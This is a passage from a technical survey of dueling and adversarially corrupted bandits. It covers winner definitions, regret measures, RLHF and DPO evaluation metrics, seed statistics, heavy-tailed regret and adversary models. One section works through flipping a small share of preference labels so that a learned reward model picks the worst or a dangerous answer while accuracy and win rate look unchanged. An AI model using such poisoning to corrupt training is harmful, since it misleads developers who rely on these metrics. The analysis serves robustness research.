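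*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) uses a nearly identical example to argue for the Borda winner. It argues that a shop choosing between T-shirt designs should prefer one that people overwhelmingly choose over the rest to one that barely wins each time. The argument is persuasive for T-shirts, but the Borda winner depends on which other designs are on the list. Without C, A would be the Borda winner with 0.51 against 0.49. Dudík and colleagues object that adding identical copies of an arm can also change the Borda winner. In this example it takes 48 identical copies of B to make A the Borda winner, because the copies draw with each other, which lowers their average. Duplicates matter most when the arms are rules for choosing actions, because a large collection of rules may contain many that behave identically.

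Jamieson and colleagues also argue that a small error in the preference table can change the Condorcet winner, because the winner depends on whether certain probabilities are above or below one half. Suppose A and B have met 10,000 times and A has won 5,100. If an adversary flips 200 of A's wins, or 2% of all the duels, A is left with 4,900 wins and B with 5,100. B now appears to beat both of the others, so it replaces A as the observed Condorcet winner.

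The same flips raise B's observed Borda score to 0.75 and lower A's to 0.50, which leaves the Borda order unchanged. An adversary would have to flip 2,300 of the 10,000 duels in A's favour to make the two Borda scores equal, whereas 100 flips would make A and B even in their own duels. Whether the 200 flips did any harm depends on the measure. If they lead a learner to settle on B instead of A, its clean Condorcet regret, which still uses the true preferences, is 0.01 a round, but its Borda regret is 0.23 a round lower.

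### Scoring both options in a pair

The learner picks two arms in each round, and they may differ in quality. Write Δ(i) for the gap between the best arm and arm i, for example q(best, i) − 1/2 when the best arm is the Condorcet winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list three ways to score a pair (i, j):

- average regret is (Δ(i) + Δ(j))/2;
- strong regret is the larger of Δ(i) and Δ(j);
- weak regret is the smaller of the two.

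If the best arm beats the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.8, the second and third arms have gaps of 0.1 and 0.3. Pairing these two arms gives a strong regret of 0.3, an average regret of 0.2 and a weak regret of 0.1. Pairing the best arm with the third gives a strong regret of 0.3, an average regret of 0.15 and a weak regret of 0.

Weak regret suits an app that shows two restaurants and lets the user go to either one, since a single good suggestion is enough. Average regret is more appropriate if the user has to use both, as when a search engine mixes results from two rankers on one page. Strong regret is never more than twice the average regret, so the two grow at the same rate. However, a learner that keeps the best arm in every pair and keeps trying other arms against it has no weak regret, while its average regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

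On the hardest instances, weak regret is no easier to keep low than average regret. In *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) prove that any learner that describes each arm by d features has a weak regret of at least order √(dT) on some instance, which was already the known lower bound for average regret.

All of these scores assume that the best arm is the same throughout, or at least well defined. If an adversary chooses a new preference table every round, assuming a Condorcet winner would force the adversary to favour the same arm each time, which Saha and colleagues say defeats the purpose of the model. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* instead compares the learner with any fixed arm k. If the learner plays xₜ and yₜ in round t, and qₜ is that round's table, the regret against k is

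R(k) = Σₜ ½ [qₜ(k, xₜ) + qₜ(k, yₜ) − 1].

In the circle of three users, a learner that always plays A has a regret of 1/6 per round against C, or about 1,667 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that draws both arms from the von Neumann winner has an expected regret of 0 against every arm.

The choice of winner also affects how much regret a learner incurs to gather information. In the three-option example, duels between A and B cannot reveal that B is the Borda winner. The learner needs duels with C, and every duel between B and C adds 0.245 to its Borda regret. Saha and colleagues show that, because of such added regret, no learner can guarantee a Borda regret below order T^(2/3) when preferences change adversarially. For Condorcet regret, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) proves a guarantee of order √T for a fixed number of arms. Ignoring constants, these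 rates are about 2,154 and 316 at T = 100,000. A low Condorcet regret in one paper and a higher Borda regret in another therefore don't show that the first algorithm is better.

### Preferences that come from rewards

Much of this difficulty disappears if each option has a hidden reward and preferences depend only on the difference in reward. In Di and colleagues' model, the probability that action a beats action b in context x is

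P(a beats b | x) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)),

where r* is the true reward and σ is the link function. The link increases with the difference in reward and satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so that the two actions' chances of winning add up to 1.

Bengs and colleagues explain link functions as the result of random error in how a judge perceives each option's reward. The judge picks whichever option seems to have the higher reward. Errors that follow a Gumbel distribution give the logistic link, and the model is known as Bradley-Terry-Luce. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone-Mosteller model. For a reward difference of 1, the better option wins with probability 0.73 under standard Gumbel errors and 0.76 under standard normal errors.

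With a link function, the option with the highest reward beats all the others and also has the highest Borda score, so all four definitions pick the same winner. The three-option example cannot arise, because if A beats B and C with the same probability, then B and C must have the same reward, and B should beat C half of the time instead of 99%. Any reward function fitted to these preferences must therefore get at least one pair wrong. If each pair has been compared equally often, the standard maximum-likelihood fit of the logistic model makes each option's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one, so it ranks the options by their Borda scores and puts B first, although A beats B.

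Di and colleagues define regret in terms of the hidden rewards. If a*ₜ is the best action for the context xₜ, and the learner picks aₜ and bₜ, then

Regret(T) = Σₜ [2r*(xₜ, a*ₜ) − r*(xₜ, aₜ) − r*(xₜ, bₜ)].

Suppose a question has three possible answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the learner shows the second and third. The regret for the round is 4 − 1 − 0 = 3. Bengs and colleagues halve this sum, as do Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, so they would report 1.5. The weak regret is 1. Adding the same constant to all three rewards would change neither the preferences nor the regret.

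Li and colleagues point out that when rewards are bounded, regret in rewards is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to regret in win probabilities. The constant can matter because the logistic curve flattens out. An action 3 units below the best loses to it 95% of the time, and one 6 units below loses 99.8% of the time. The second action has twice the regret in rewards but only about 10% more in win probabilities. On the flat part of the curve, labels also give little information about the size of a reward difference, so Di and colleagues assume that the slope of the link function never falls below some positive number κ. For the logistic link, the slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 and about 0.0025 at a difference of 6.

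### Learners trained once on a fixed set of comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often collect all the comparisons before training. They fit a reward model to the labels, usually with the logistic link, and then adjust a language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It treats the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one as the answer's reward, up to a scale factor.

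A preference learner trained on a fixed dataset doesn't choose which pairs people compare and isn't penalized for bad options in the data, so cumulative regret doesn't apply. It is judged instead by its final policy π, which selects an answer π(x) for each context x.

The suboptimality gap is the counterpart of a bandit learner's simple regret. It is the average reward that the policy gives up compared with the best answer:

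SubOpt(π) = E[r*(x, a*(x)) − r*(x, π(x))],

where the expectation runs over contexts and, if the policy answers at random, over its answers too. Some work on language models also charges the policy for its distance from the original model, as Li and colleagues note. The suboptimality gap is the closest of the usual measures to what a developer cares about, but computing it requires the true reward, which is available only in simulations. It is also an average, so a gap of 0.01 could mean a loss of 0.01 on every question or a loss of 1 on every hundredth question.

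Developers can measure held-out preference accuracy using only labels. They set some comparisons aside during training and count how often the model gives the higher reward to the labeled winner. Label noise limits this accuracy. If the better answer wins 70% of the time, even the true reward function will agree with only about 70% of the labels. If someone flipped labels in the held-out set in the same way as in the training set, a model that has learned the flips will score higher than one that has not.

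With DPO, accuracy can also be high without much change in what the model writes. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1, and training changes these to 0.002 and 0.05. The comparison counts as correct because the preferred answer's probability doubled while the rejected one's halved, but the model still produces the rejected answer 25 times as often.

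Win rate comes closer to testing the policy itself. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, compares the policy's answers with those of a reference policy, and the win rate is the share that the policy wins. It inherits any bias of the judge, and it depends on the reference. In the three-option example, policies that always choose A, B or C have these win rates:

| Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
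|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Always B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Always C | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

A developer who tests against C will choose B, and one who tests against A or B will choose A. Win rate also counts narrow and disastrous losses equally.

A learner can predict nearly all the true labels correctly and still choose the worst option when a few labels are corrupted. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, people compare every pair once, and the labels contain no noise. The worst answer appears in 99 of the 4,950 comparisons. If an adversary flips those 99 labels, 2% of the total, the data perfectly fit a ranking that puts the worst answer first and keeps the others in order. A learner that fits these data still agrees with 98% of the true labels, but it will choose the worst of the 100 answers.

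The attack is harder to notice if it covers only a few questions. If there are 1,000 such questions and the adversary flips labels on 50 of them, it changes 0.1% of all labels. The learner matches 99.9% of the true labels and 100% of the altered ones, and it wins 95% of the time against a reference that always gives a middling answer. If rewards run from 0 to 1, its suboptimality gap is 0.05. If the worst answer to each of the 50 questions is dangerous and has a reward of −20, the gap rises to 1.05, but the accuracy and win rate don't change.

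Real datasets compare far fewer answers per question, and a reward model generalizes from one question to similar ones. Correct labels on related questions might therefore outweigh the flipped ones, but the flipped labels could also cause errors on questions whose labels the adversary did not change.

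## Why results are averaged over random seeds, and what the mean hides

Experimenters usually estimate expected regret by averaging n runs from different seeds. One run isn't enough, as the Explore-first learner in the two-arm example shows. With 100 trials of each arm and 100,000 rounds, its regret is 10 units in about 93% of runs and 9,990 in the other 7%, so its expected regret is about 709. No single run comes close to that value, and in most runs the regret is only about one-seventieth of it.

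### What the mean of n runs estimates

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the regrets of n runs on the same instance with the same source of corruption. If the seeds are independent, their mean has the expected regret for that instance and that corruption as its own expectation. If one run has standard deviation σ, the sum of n runs has variance nσ², so the mean has variance σ²/n and standard deviation

standard error = σ/√n.

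For Explore-first, the standard deviation across runs, σ, is about 2,550. The standard error of the mean is about 800 with 10 runs, 255 with 100 and 25 with 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a single run of a learning algorithm to a single rat in a maze. A biologist who wants to describe a subspecies studies many animals, because any one of them may be unusually lazy or fit. Similarly, an algorithm with fixed settings produces many individual learners, and the researcher wants to know about the algorithm. The paper first shows one run of a standard reinforcement learning method in a simple maze. The run reaches near-optimal performance, but there is no way to tell from it alone whether this was luck. The paper then plots 30 runs of the same method, and the best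 and worst differ widely.

Results can differ between random seeds for two reasons. Some learners, such as neural networks, start from random initial values, and each learner then sees its own stream of data.

### The interval for the mean and the spread of the runs

A 95% confidence interval for the mean is usually

x̄ ± t · s/√n,

where x̄ is the average of the runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier of 2.78 for five runs, 2.26 for ten and close to 1.96 for large n. If many experimenters repeated the whole simulation with new seeds, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true expected regret. This holds exactly when the regrets follow a normal distribution, and approximately when n is large enough for the mean to do so.

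Suppose 100 runs have an average regret of 230 and a standard deviation of 96. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 211 to 249. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about 42 and 418. With 10,000 runs, the confidence interval would shrink to about 228 to 232, but the runs would be as scattered as before. Someone who plans to use the learner once needs the range for individual runs.

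Papers often plot a learning curve with a shaded band showing either one standard deviation or one standard error. With 100 runs, the standard error band is a tenth as wide, so a reader who mistakes it for the standard deviation will think the learner is far more consistent than it is.

### Paired seeds

An experimenter can compare two learners by running both with the same random numbers. For each seed, the simulation fixes in advance the reward each arm will give on its first pull, its second pull and so on, and both learners draw their rewards from this table. Their adversaries also use the same random numbers, although an adversary that reacts to the learner may still act differently against each one. The experimenter then subtracts one learner's regret from the other's for each seed and averages the n differences.

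If the two regrets have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the average difference has variance

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n.

Suppose both standard deviations are 96. With independent seeds, ρ is 0 and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 136. If pairing raises ρ to 0.8, this falls to about 61, and the experimenter needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

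Running two learners with the same seed does not guarantee correlated results. If each program draws both rewards and random choices from a single stream, the two streams fall out of step as soon as the learners use different numbers of draws, and the correlation may vanish. Using separate generators for each arm, the learner and the adversary avoids this problem. The experimenter also has to analyse the differences seed by seed, because a test that treats the two sets of runs as independent loses the benefit of the correlation.

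### A failure in one run out of twenty

Suppose a learner ends with a regret of 40 in 95% of runs and 1,000 in the other 5%. Its expected regret is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 88, and the standard deviation is about 209. An experimenter who uses ten seeds will report one of the following:

| Failures among ten runs | Probability | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 40 |
| 1 | 31.5% | 136 |
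| 2 or more | 8.6% | 232 or more |

In about 60% of these experiments, all ten runs give 40, so the reported mean is less than half the true mean of 88 and the standard deviation is zero. No ten-seed experiment can produce a mean close to 88. The average over all such experiments is still 88, because the high results balance the low ones, but a reader sees only one experiment.

If each run has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is 0.95ⁿ. This is 77% for 5 seeds and 21% for 30, and it first drops below 5% at 59. More generally, if a failure has a small probability p, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Ten runs without a failure are consistent, at the same level of confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%. Seeing one failure gives only a rough idea of how often failures occur. Estimating the mean of 88 to within 10% would take about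 2,200 runs.

Statistical tests don't solve the problem if the failures are missing from the data. Suppose a second learner always ends with a regret of about 60, which is better than the first learner's average. In 60% of ten-seed comparisons, the first learner will still have lower regret on every seed, by about 20 units, and the difference will be highly significant on a standard test. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, fails in the same way, because resampling ten values of 40 yields only values of 40.

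### Evidence on the number of seeds

The debate over seed counts began in deep reinforcement learning, where a learner is a neural network and one run can take hours or days. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. All the deep reinforcement learning papers they reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only the best runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recounts these findings and explains them in terms of two kinds of statistical error.

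A false positive occurs when a test finds a difference between algorithms that perform equally well. Researchers usually set its probability, α, to 0.05. A false negative occurs when a test misses a real difference, and the power of a test is the probability of avoiding this. More seeds raise the power at a fixed α. For a test with α = 0.05 and power of 80%, a standard approximation puts the number of seeds per algorithm at

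n ≈ 16 σ²/ε²,

where ε is the true difference between the means. If the difference equals one standard deviation, each algorithm needs about 16 seeds, and if it is half a standard deviation, about 63. With five seeds each, a test has only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of one full standard deviation.

Five seeds can also produce a false positive. Colas and colleagues used five seeds each to compare two algorithms that perform equally well on a simulated running task. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gave a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564, which excludes zero, so both tests found a significant difference. At a significance level (α) of 0.05, even a test that works perfectly should give a false positive in one in twenty comparisons of equal algorithms. Across 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one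 is 64%, so Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter α when there are many comparisons.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how reliable confidence intervals are. They ran eight standard reinforcement learning algorithms on fourteen classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, and treated the resulting distributions as the true ones. They then drew 1,000 artificial experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and counted how often 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true value. According to the text, when every task counted equally, the intervals contained the true value 95% of the time only with more than 100 seeds. The plot's caption gives the threshold as 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how they weighted the tasks.

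One of these weightings comes from a game against an opponent who chooses the weights, so that no algorithm can come first merely because the tasks suit it. Intervals under this weighting were reliable with few seeds, but only because they were wide. Scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and at 100 seeds the intervals still had an average width of 0.183, compared with 0.150 for equal weights. Many of the intervals overlapped, and the experiments could not rank the algorithms. Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computation when environments are slow.

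Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) make a more lenient recommendation in *CRAX*, a newer benchmark that runs simulated robots on graphics hardware, which makes repeated training much faster. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and measured half the width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean. On average, this fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. It fell slowly after that, so they chose ten seeds for their main results.

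On two of the tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later runs differed. Even with 20 seeds, the hardest tasks had intervals of about 30%, because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy. In the 40/1,000 example, too, the interval has zero width until the first failure, then widens abruptly. A rule that stops adding seeds once the interval is narrow would therefore tend to stop before that failure. Jordan and colleagues checked whether the intervals contained the true mean, which is a stricter test than whether they had stopped shrinking.

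Some current papers use more seeds. For example, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) reports means over 50 seeds with 95% bootstrap intervals. Bandit simulations usually take far less computation than training a neural network, so there is less reason to stop at ten runs, as Di and colleagues did in their simulations with corrupted preferences.

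Another proposal is to replace the mean with the interquartile mean, for which Jordan and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues (2021). It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so it is less sensitive to outliers and can detect differences with fewer seeds. But Jordan and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean for finding algorithms that work reliably, because it includes the bad runs. In the 40/1,000 example, the interquartile mean of the full distribution is 40, so the failures would not show up in it even with a million seeds.

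### Why a learner with low expected regret can fail badly

Rare failures also occur in bandit learners whose expected regret reaches the theoretical lower bound. One example is KL-UCB, a version of UCB whose margin is based on kl(p, q), which measures how quickly data from an arm with mean p rule out a mean of q. After n pulls with an average reward of p, the arm's upper bound is roughly the largest q for which n · kl(p, q) ≤ log T. When rewards are 0 or 1, KL-UCB's expected regret matches the Lai-Robbins lower bound for large T.

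Suppose the two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5, T is 100,000, and the first arm returns 0 on each of its first 17 pulls. Its average is then 0, and since kl(0, q) = log(1/(1 − q)), its upper bound rises to only 1 − T^(−1/17), or about 0.49, by the end of the run. The second arm's average settles near 0.5, and its upper bound stays above 0.49. The learner therefore plays the second arm in nearly all the remaining rounds and loses almost 10,000 units of reward.

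Seventeen zeros in a row from an arm with mean 0.6 have a probability of 0.4¹⁷, about one in six million. For a general horizon, the number of zeros needed is about log(T)/log 2, and their probability is

0.4^(log T/log 2) = T^(−1.32).

The learner can set an arm aside after only order log T pulls, and the probability of a streak of bad luck that long shrinks only as a power of T. A lucky streak on the second arm is much less dangerous, because the learner keeps playing an arm that looks good. The streak would have to last for order T pulls, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T.

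Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, turn this argument into a theorem. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the means of the best and second-best arms, and suppose that the best arm's early rewards average z, some value below μ₂. A learner that meets the Lai-Robbins bound plays an arm that looks like this about log(T)/kl(z, μ₂) times. The probability that the best arm looks this bad for that many pulls is about e^(−kl(z, μ₁) · log(T)/kl(z, μ₂)), or

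T^(−kl(z, μ₁)/kl(z, μ₂)).

A large loss is most likely to occur through the value of z that makes this exponent closest to zero. For normally distributed rewards with equal variances, the ratio is ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))². With means of 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.44 at z = 0 and about 1.05 at z = −4, and it approaches 1 as z falls further. The probability of a loss proportional to T is therefore about 1/T.

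By Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds cT is at most the expected regret divided by cT. When the expected regret is of order log(T), this bound is of order log(T)/T.

The theorem covers more than these complete failures. Let N be the number of times the learner plays the second-best arm. For a learner that achieves the Lai-Robbins bound on every instance in a suitable family of reward distributions,

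log P(N > x) / log x → −1 as T grows,

uniformly for x between T^γ and (1 − γ)T, for any γ between 0 and 1. In other words, P(N > x) is about 1/x across this range, apart from factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any power of x. The condition on the family holds for normal rewards with a known variance and for most other continuous rewards whose left tails are thin. Within such a family, the result applies to every instance, however large the gap.

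Rewards of 1 or 0 don't meet the condition, which is why the earlier calculation gave an exponent of −1.32. For these rewards, the exponent is −log(1 − μ₁)/log(1 − μ₂). With means of 0.51 and 0.50 it is about −1.03, and it approaches −1 as the means get closer together.

### Small effect on the mean, large effect on the variance

A loss of ΔT with probability 1/T adds only Δ to the expected regret, whatever the horizon. But it adds (ΔT)²/T = Δ²T to the mean squared regret. Fan and Glynn also give the behaviour of ordinary runs for normal rewards with variance 1: with two arms, the regret has a mean of about 2 log(T)/Δ and a variance of about 8 log(T)/Δ². For a gap of 0.1, the two contributions compare as follows:

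| Horizon T | Mean of ordinary runs | Added by failures | Variance of ordinary runs | Added by failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 230 | 0.1 | 9,210 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 322 | 0.1 | 12,900 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 414 | 0.1 | 16,600 | 10 million |

The figures are rough because the theorem gives only the power of T. At 100,000 rounds most of the variance still comes from ordinary runs, but over long enough horizons nearly all of it comes from failures. Fan and Glynn prove that, for any δ > 0, the mean of N^(1+δ) grows at nearly the rate T^δ or faster, so low expected regret does not guarantee a small mean square.

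An experimenter will hardly ever see this variance. At a horizon of 10 million, it would take about 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one complete failure. A typical simulation with 100 seeds would contain only ordinary runs and give a standard deviation of about 114, when the true value is about 340.

Failures become much more common if the learner slightly underestimates the variance of the noise. For normally distributed rewards, Fan and Glynn show that the probability of a complete failure scales as T^(−σ²/σ₀²) instead of T^(−1), where σ² is the variance the designer assumed and σ₀² is the actual variance. If the actual variance is twice the assumed one, this probability is about 1/√T, or one run in 316 at T = 100,000. Expected regret then grows roughly as √T instead of log T.

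Rewards that come in good or bad streaks have a similar effect. Fan and Glynn consider a best arm that gives a reward of 1 in 80% of rounds and a second-best arm with a mean of 0.7. With independent rewards, the exponent is −1.34. If the best arm instead gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, its mean is still 0.8, but the exponent rises to −0.58. Building work next to a restaurant can cause a bad streak, and an adversary can create one by changing a few early rewards.

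### Safer learners and their cost

Both papers on regret tails propose more exploration as a remedy. Fan and Glynn's version widens the KL-UCB bound by replacing log T with about (1 + b) log T. The learner then explores 1 + b times as much, and the tail exponent becomes −(1 + b) or lower. Setting b = 1 roughly doubles the expected regret on a given instance and reduces the probability of a complete failure from about 1/T to 1/T² or less. It also keeps the exponent at −1 or below even if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

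This probability still falls only as a power of T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu prove in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (2022) that no learner can do much better if its expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every fixed instance. They call a learner light-tailed if its probability of losing an amount proportional to T is at most e^(−C·T^β) for some positive C and β, whatever the instance. A learner with regret of order log T on every instance can't be light-tailed, but one that guarantees regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, on the hardest instance can be if it accepts higher regret on easy ones.

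Their learner changes only the margin of error. A standard margin after n pulls is σ√(η log T/n), where σ measures the noise and η is a tuning constant. Simchi-Levi and colleagues use

σ√(ηT log T)/n,

which is larger by a factor of √(T/n). At T = 100,000, it is about 32 times as wide after 100 pulls and about 3 times as wide after 10,000. The learner is therefore very slow to give up on an arm at the start, but its margin shrinks faster as the data accumulate.

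For two arms, Successive Elimination with this margin has expected regret of at most order √(T log T) on every instance. The probability that its regret exceeds cT^α is e^(−Ω(T^(α−1/2))) for any α between 1/2 and 1, where Ω stands for at least a constant multiple. For regret proportional to T, the exponent is of order √T. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no learner with near-optimal worst-case expected regret can make this probability fall faster. A modified margin extends the result to K arms, where the probability of regret above x is about e^(−Ω(x/√(KT))), apart from logarithmic factors.

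With the standard margin, Successive Elimination loses about 920 units in the usual two-arm example at T = 100,000. With the safer margin, √(2T log T)/n, it drops the second arm when the gap exceeds twice the margin, which happens after about 30,300 pulls and a loss of about 3,030 units. This loss is the same for larger gaps, because doubling the gap halves the number of pulls but doubles the loss from each. With a gap of 0.5, the standard learner loses only about 180 units, while the safer one still loses about 3,030.

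Smaller constants can reduce this loss in practice. Simchi-Levi and colleagues simulated two arms with means of 0.2 and 0.8 and normal noise with standard deviation 1, over 500 rounds and 5,000 runs. Always playing the better arm would earn 400 on average. Standard UCB earned between 350 and 390, depending on the tuning, and their version earned 393 at its best setting. The best averages are almost equal, but the distributions differ. With small margins, many runs of standard UCB earned only about 100, the average for always playing the worse arm. If such runs accounted for the whole shortfall from 400 at the lowest setting, about one run in six would have been stuck on the worse arm. Their version had almost no such runs.

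The new UCB still depends on its tuning. With four arms and the widest margin Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested, it earned 310 on average, against 369 for standard UCB at the same nominal setting. They warn against comparing the two learners directly at equal settings, because each uses the tuning constant differently. The low average nevertheless shows that too much exploration can greatly reduce earnings in a short experiment.

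### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

Researchers who care about bad runs can also report quantiles of regret. The α-quantile of regret R is the smallest x for which P(R ≤ x) ≥ α. The median is the 0.5-quantile, and a high-probability bound with failure probability δ is an upper bound on the (1 − δ)-quantile. Quantiles measure how often regret exceeds a limit, but not by how much.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures this excess. At level α it is the average regret in the worst 1 − α of runs:

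CVaR_α = (1/(1 − α)) ∫ q(u) du, integrated from α to 1,

where q(u) is the u-quantile. At α = 0 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the largest possible regret. The two learners from before, one with a regret of 40 or 1,000 and the other always at 60, compare as follows:

| Statistic | 40 or 1,000 | Always 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88 | 60 |
| Median | 40 | 60 |
| 95% quantile | 40 | 60 |
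| 96% quantile | 1,000 | 60 |
| CVaR at 90% | 520 | 60 |
| CVaR at 95% | 1,000 | 60 |

The first learner is better at the 95% quantile, but the second is much better at the 96% quantile. A quantile can jump whenever the failure rate is close to the chosen level, so a single quantile can be as misleading as a mean. CVaR at 90% is the average of the worst tenth of runs, half of which are failures here, and it changes smoothly with the failure rate.

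CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean because it depends on fewer runs. At the 95% level, 100 seeds provide five relevant values and ten seeds provide half of one. The estimate can also miss failures that don't occur in the sampled runs. If ten runs all give 40, the estimated CVaR is 40 at every level.

Even the exact CVaR can give little weight to the failures that Fan and Glynn describe. A loss of ΔT with probability 1/T adds about Δ/(1 − α) to CVaR as long as 1 − α is larger than 1/T. With a gap Δ of 0.1 and α = 0.99, it adds about 10 units, although the loss itself is 10,000 units at T = 100,000 and 1 million at T = 10 million. CVaR would show such failures clearly only if α were close to 1 − 1/T. A simulation has almost no data at that level, so the probability has to come from a proof.

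Fan and Glynn also cite research that applies quantiles and CVaR to each arm's rewards rather than to the learner's regret. An arm with a lower mean may then count as best because it has fewer bad outcomes. CVaR of regret doesn't change which arm is best and describes how reliably the learner finds it.

### More seeds do not test more attacks

All of these statistics describe regret under one attack, because a new seed changes the adversary's random choices but not its rule. Even a million runs of an attack that corrupts rewards only in the last 1,000 rounds won't show whether the learner can recover from corrupted rewards in the first 20.

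An experimenter could also draw the attack at random, but then the result depends on how likely the harmful attacks are. Suppose an adversary may flip 5 labels out of 100, and the experimenter picks a different set of 5 at random for each run. If exactly one of the roughly 75 million possible sets makes the learner fail, a million runs have only about a 1.3% chance of including it, and that set has almost no effect on the expected regret. An adversary that knows which 5 labels to flip can cause the failure every time.

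## Adversaries, corruption budgets and cheap attacks

Papers differ in how they measure the corruption budget C and how much information they give the adversary, and both choices affect how much harm a given C can do.

### Two ways to count corruption

As before, rₜ(i) is arm i's true reward in round t and r̃ₜ(i) is its reward after tampering. Lykouris and colleagues add up the largest change in each round:

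C = Σₜ maxᵢ |r̃ₜ(i) − rₜ(i)|.

Gupta and colleagues first describe C as the number of rounds the adversary corrupts, then adopt the sum as the more general measure. With rewards between 0 and 1, no round adds more than 1 to the sum, so the sum never exceeds the count. A guarantee for every adversary whose sum is at most C therefore also covers every adversary that corrupts at most C rounds. The reverse doesn't hold, because an adversary that lowers a restaurant's ratings by 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds has a sum of 100 but a count of 1,000.

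For flipped preference labels, the two measures are equal. If the label is 1 when the first option wins and 0 when the second wins, a flip changes it by exactly 1, so every corrupted round adds 1 to both the sum and the count. The same is true of rewards that can only be 0 or 1.

Because the formula takes a maximum over arms, it counts only the largest change in each round, however many arms the adversary changes. It counts that change even if the learner then plays an arm that the adversary did not change. An adversary that sees the learner's choice first has no reason to change the other arms. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023) note in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* that the sum then reduces to the changes in the rewards of the arms that the learner plays.

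C can be a fixed cap or a random quantity. Lykouris and colleagues require the total corruption to stay below C in every possible run, so the analyst knows C, though the learner may not. Gupta and colleagues let the adversary follow any rule and measure afterwards how much it changed. Suppose the first arm's rewards are 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.6, and the adversary's rule is to set the first 300 of them to 0. Each reward that would have been 1 adds 1 to C, so C averages 180 and falls between about 163 and 197 in 95% of runs.

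The difference is larger for an adversary that corrupts 10,000 rounds in 1% of runs and none in the rest. A fixed cap would have to be 10,000, although the mean corruption is 100. Gupta and colleagues' high-probability bound uses the corruption that occurred in the run, so it stays low in the 99% of runs without corruption. Their bound on expected regret uses the mean, E[C].

### What the adversary knows, and when it acts

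The four main sources of corruption differ in how much they can respond to the learner:

| Source | When it decides | What it can use | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random contamination | By chance in each round | Nothing about the run | Average-case |
| Oblivious schedule | Before the first round | The learner's algorithm | Worst-case |
| Weak adversary | In each round, before the learner draws its arm | Past rounds, current rewards and the learner's probabilities | Worst-case |
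| Strong adversary | In each round, after the learner has chosen | All of the above and the chosen arm | Worst-case |

Names for these adversaries vary between papers. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls the oblivious schedule "weak" and the adversary that acts just before the draw "medium". *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) calls the adversary that acts before the draw "oblivious" and the one that acts afterwards "targeted". Because the same word can refer to adversaries of very different strength, a reader comparing two guarantees has to check the order of moves.

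Strong adversaries are realistic in large systems. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, point out that recommendation services often choose the item, record the reward and update the learner in separate modules. Someone who gains access to the connection between them sees both the choice and the reward before they reach the learner.

An adversary that sees the learner's choice can save its budget for rewards the learner will observe. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the others always give 0, and C is 500. A weak adversary can hide the good arm by setting its reward to 0 for the first 500 rounds. The learner has to guess during those rounds, and loses about 450 units on average over the possible positions of the good arm. A strong adversary changes the reward only when the learner plays the good arm. The learner sees only zeros until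 it has played that arm 501 times, and since it doesn't know which arm is good, it has to try the others about as often. On average over the ten positions, it loses at least about 2,250 units.

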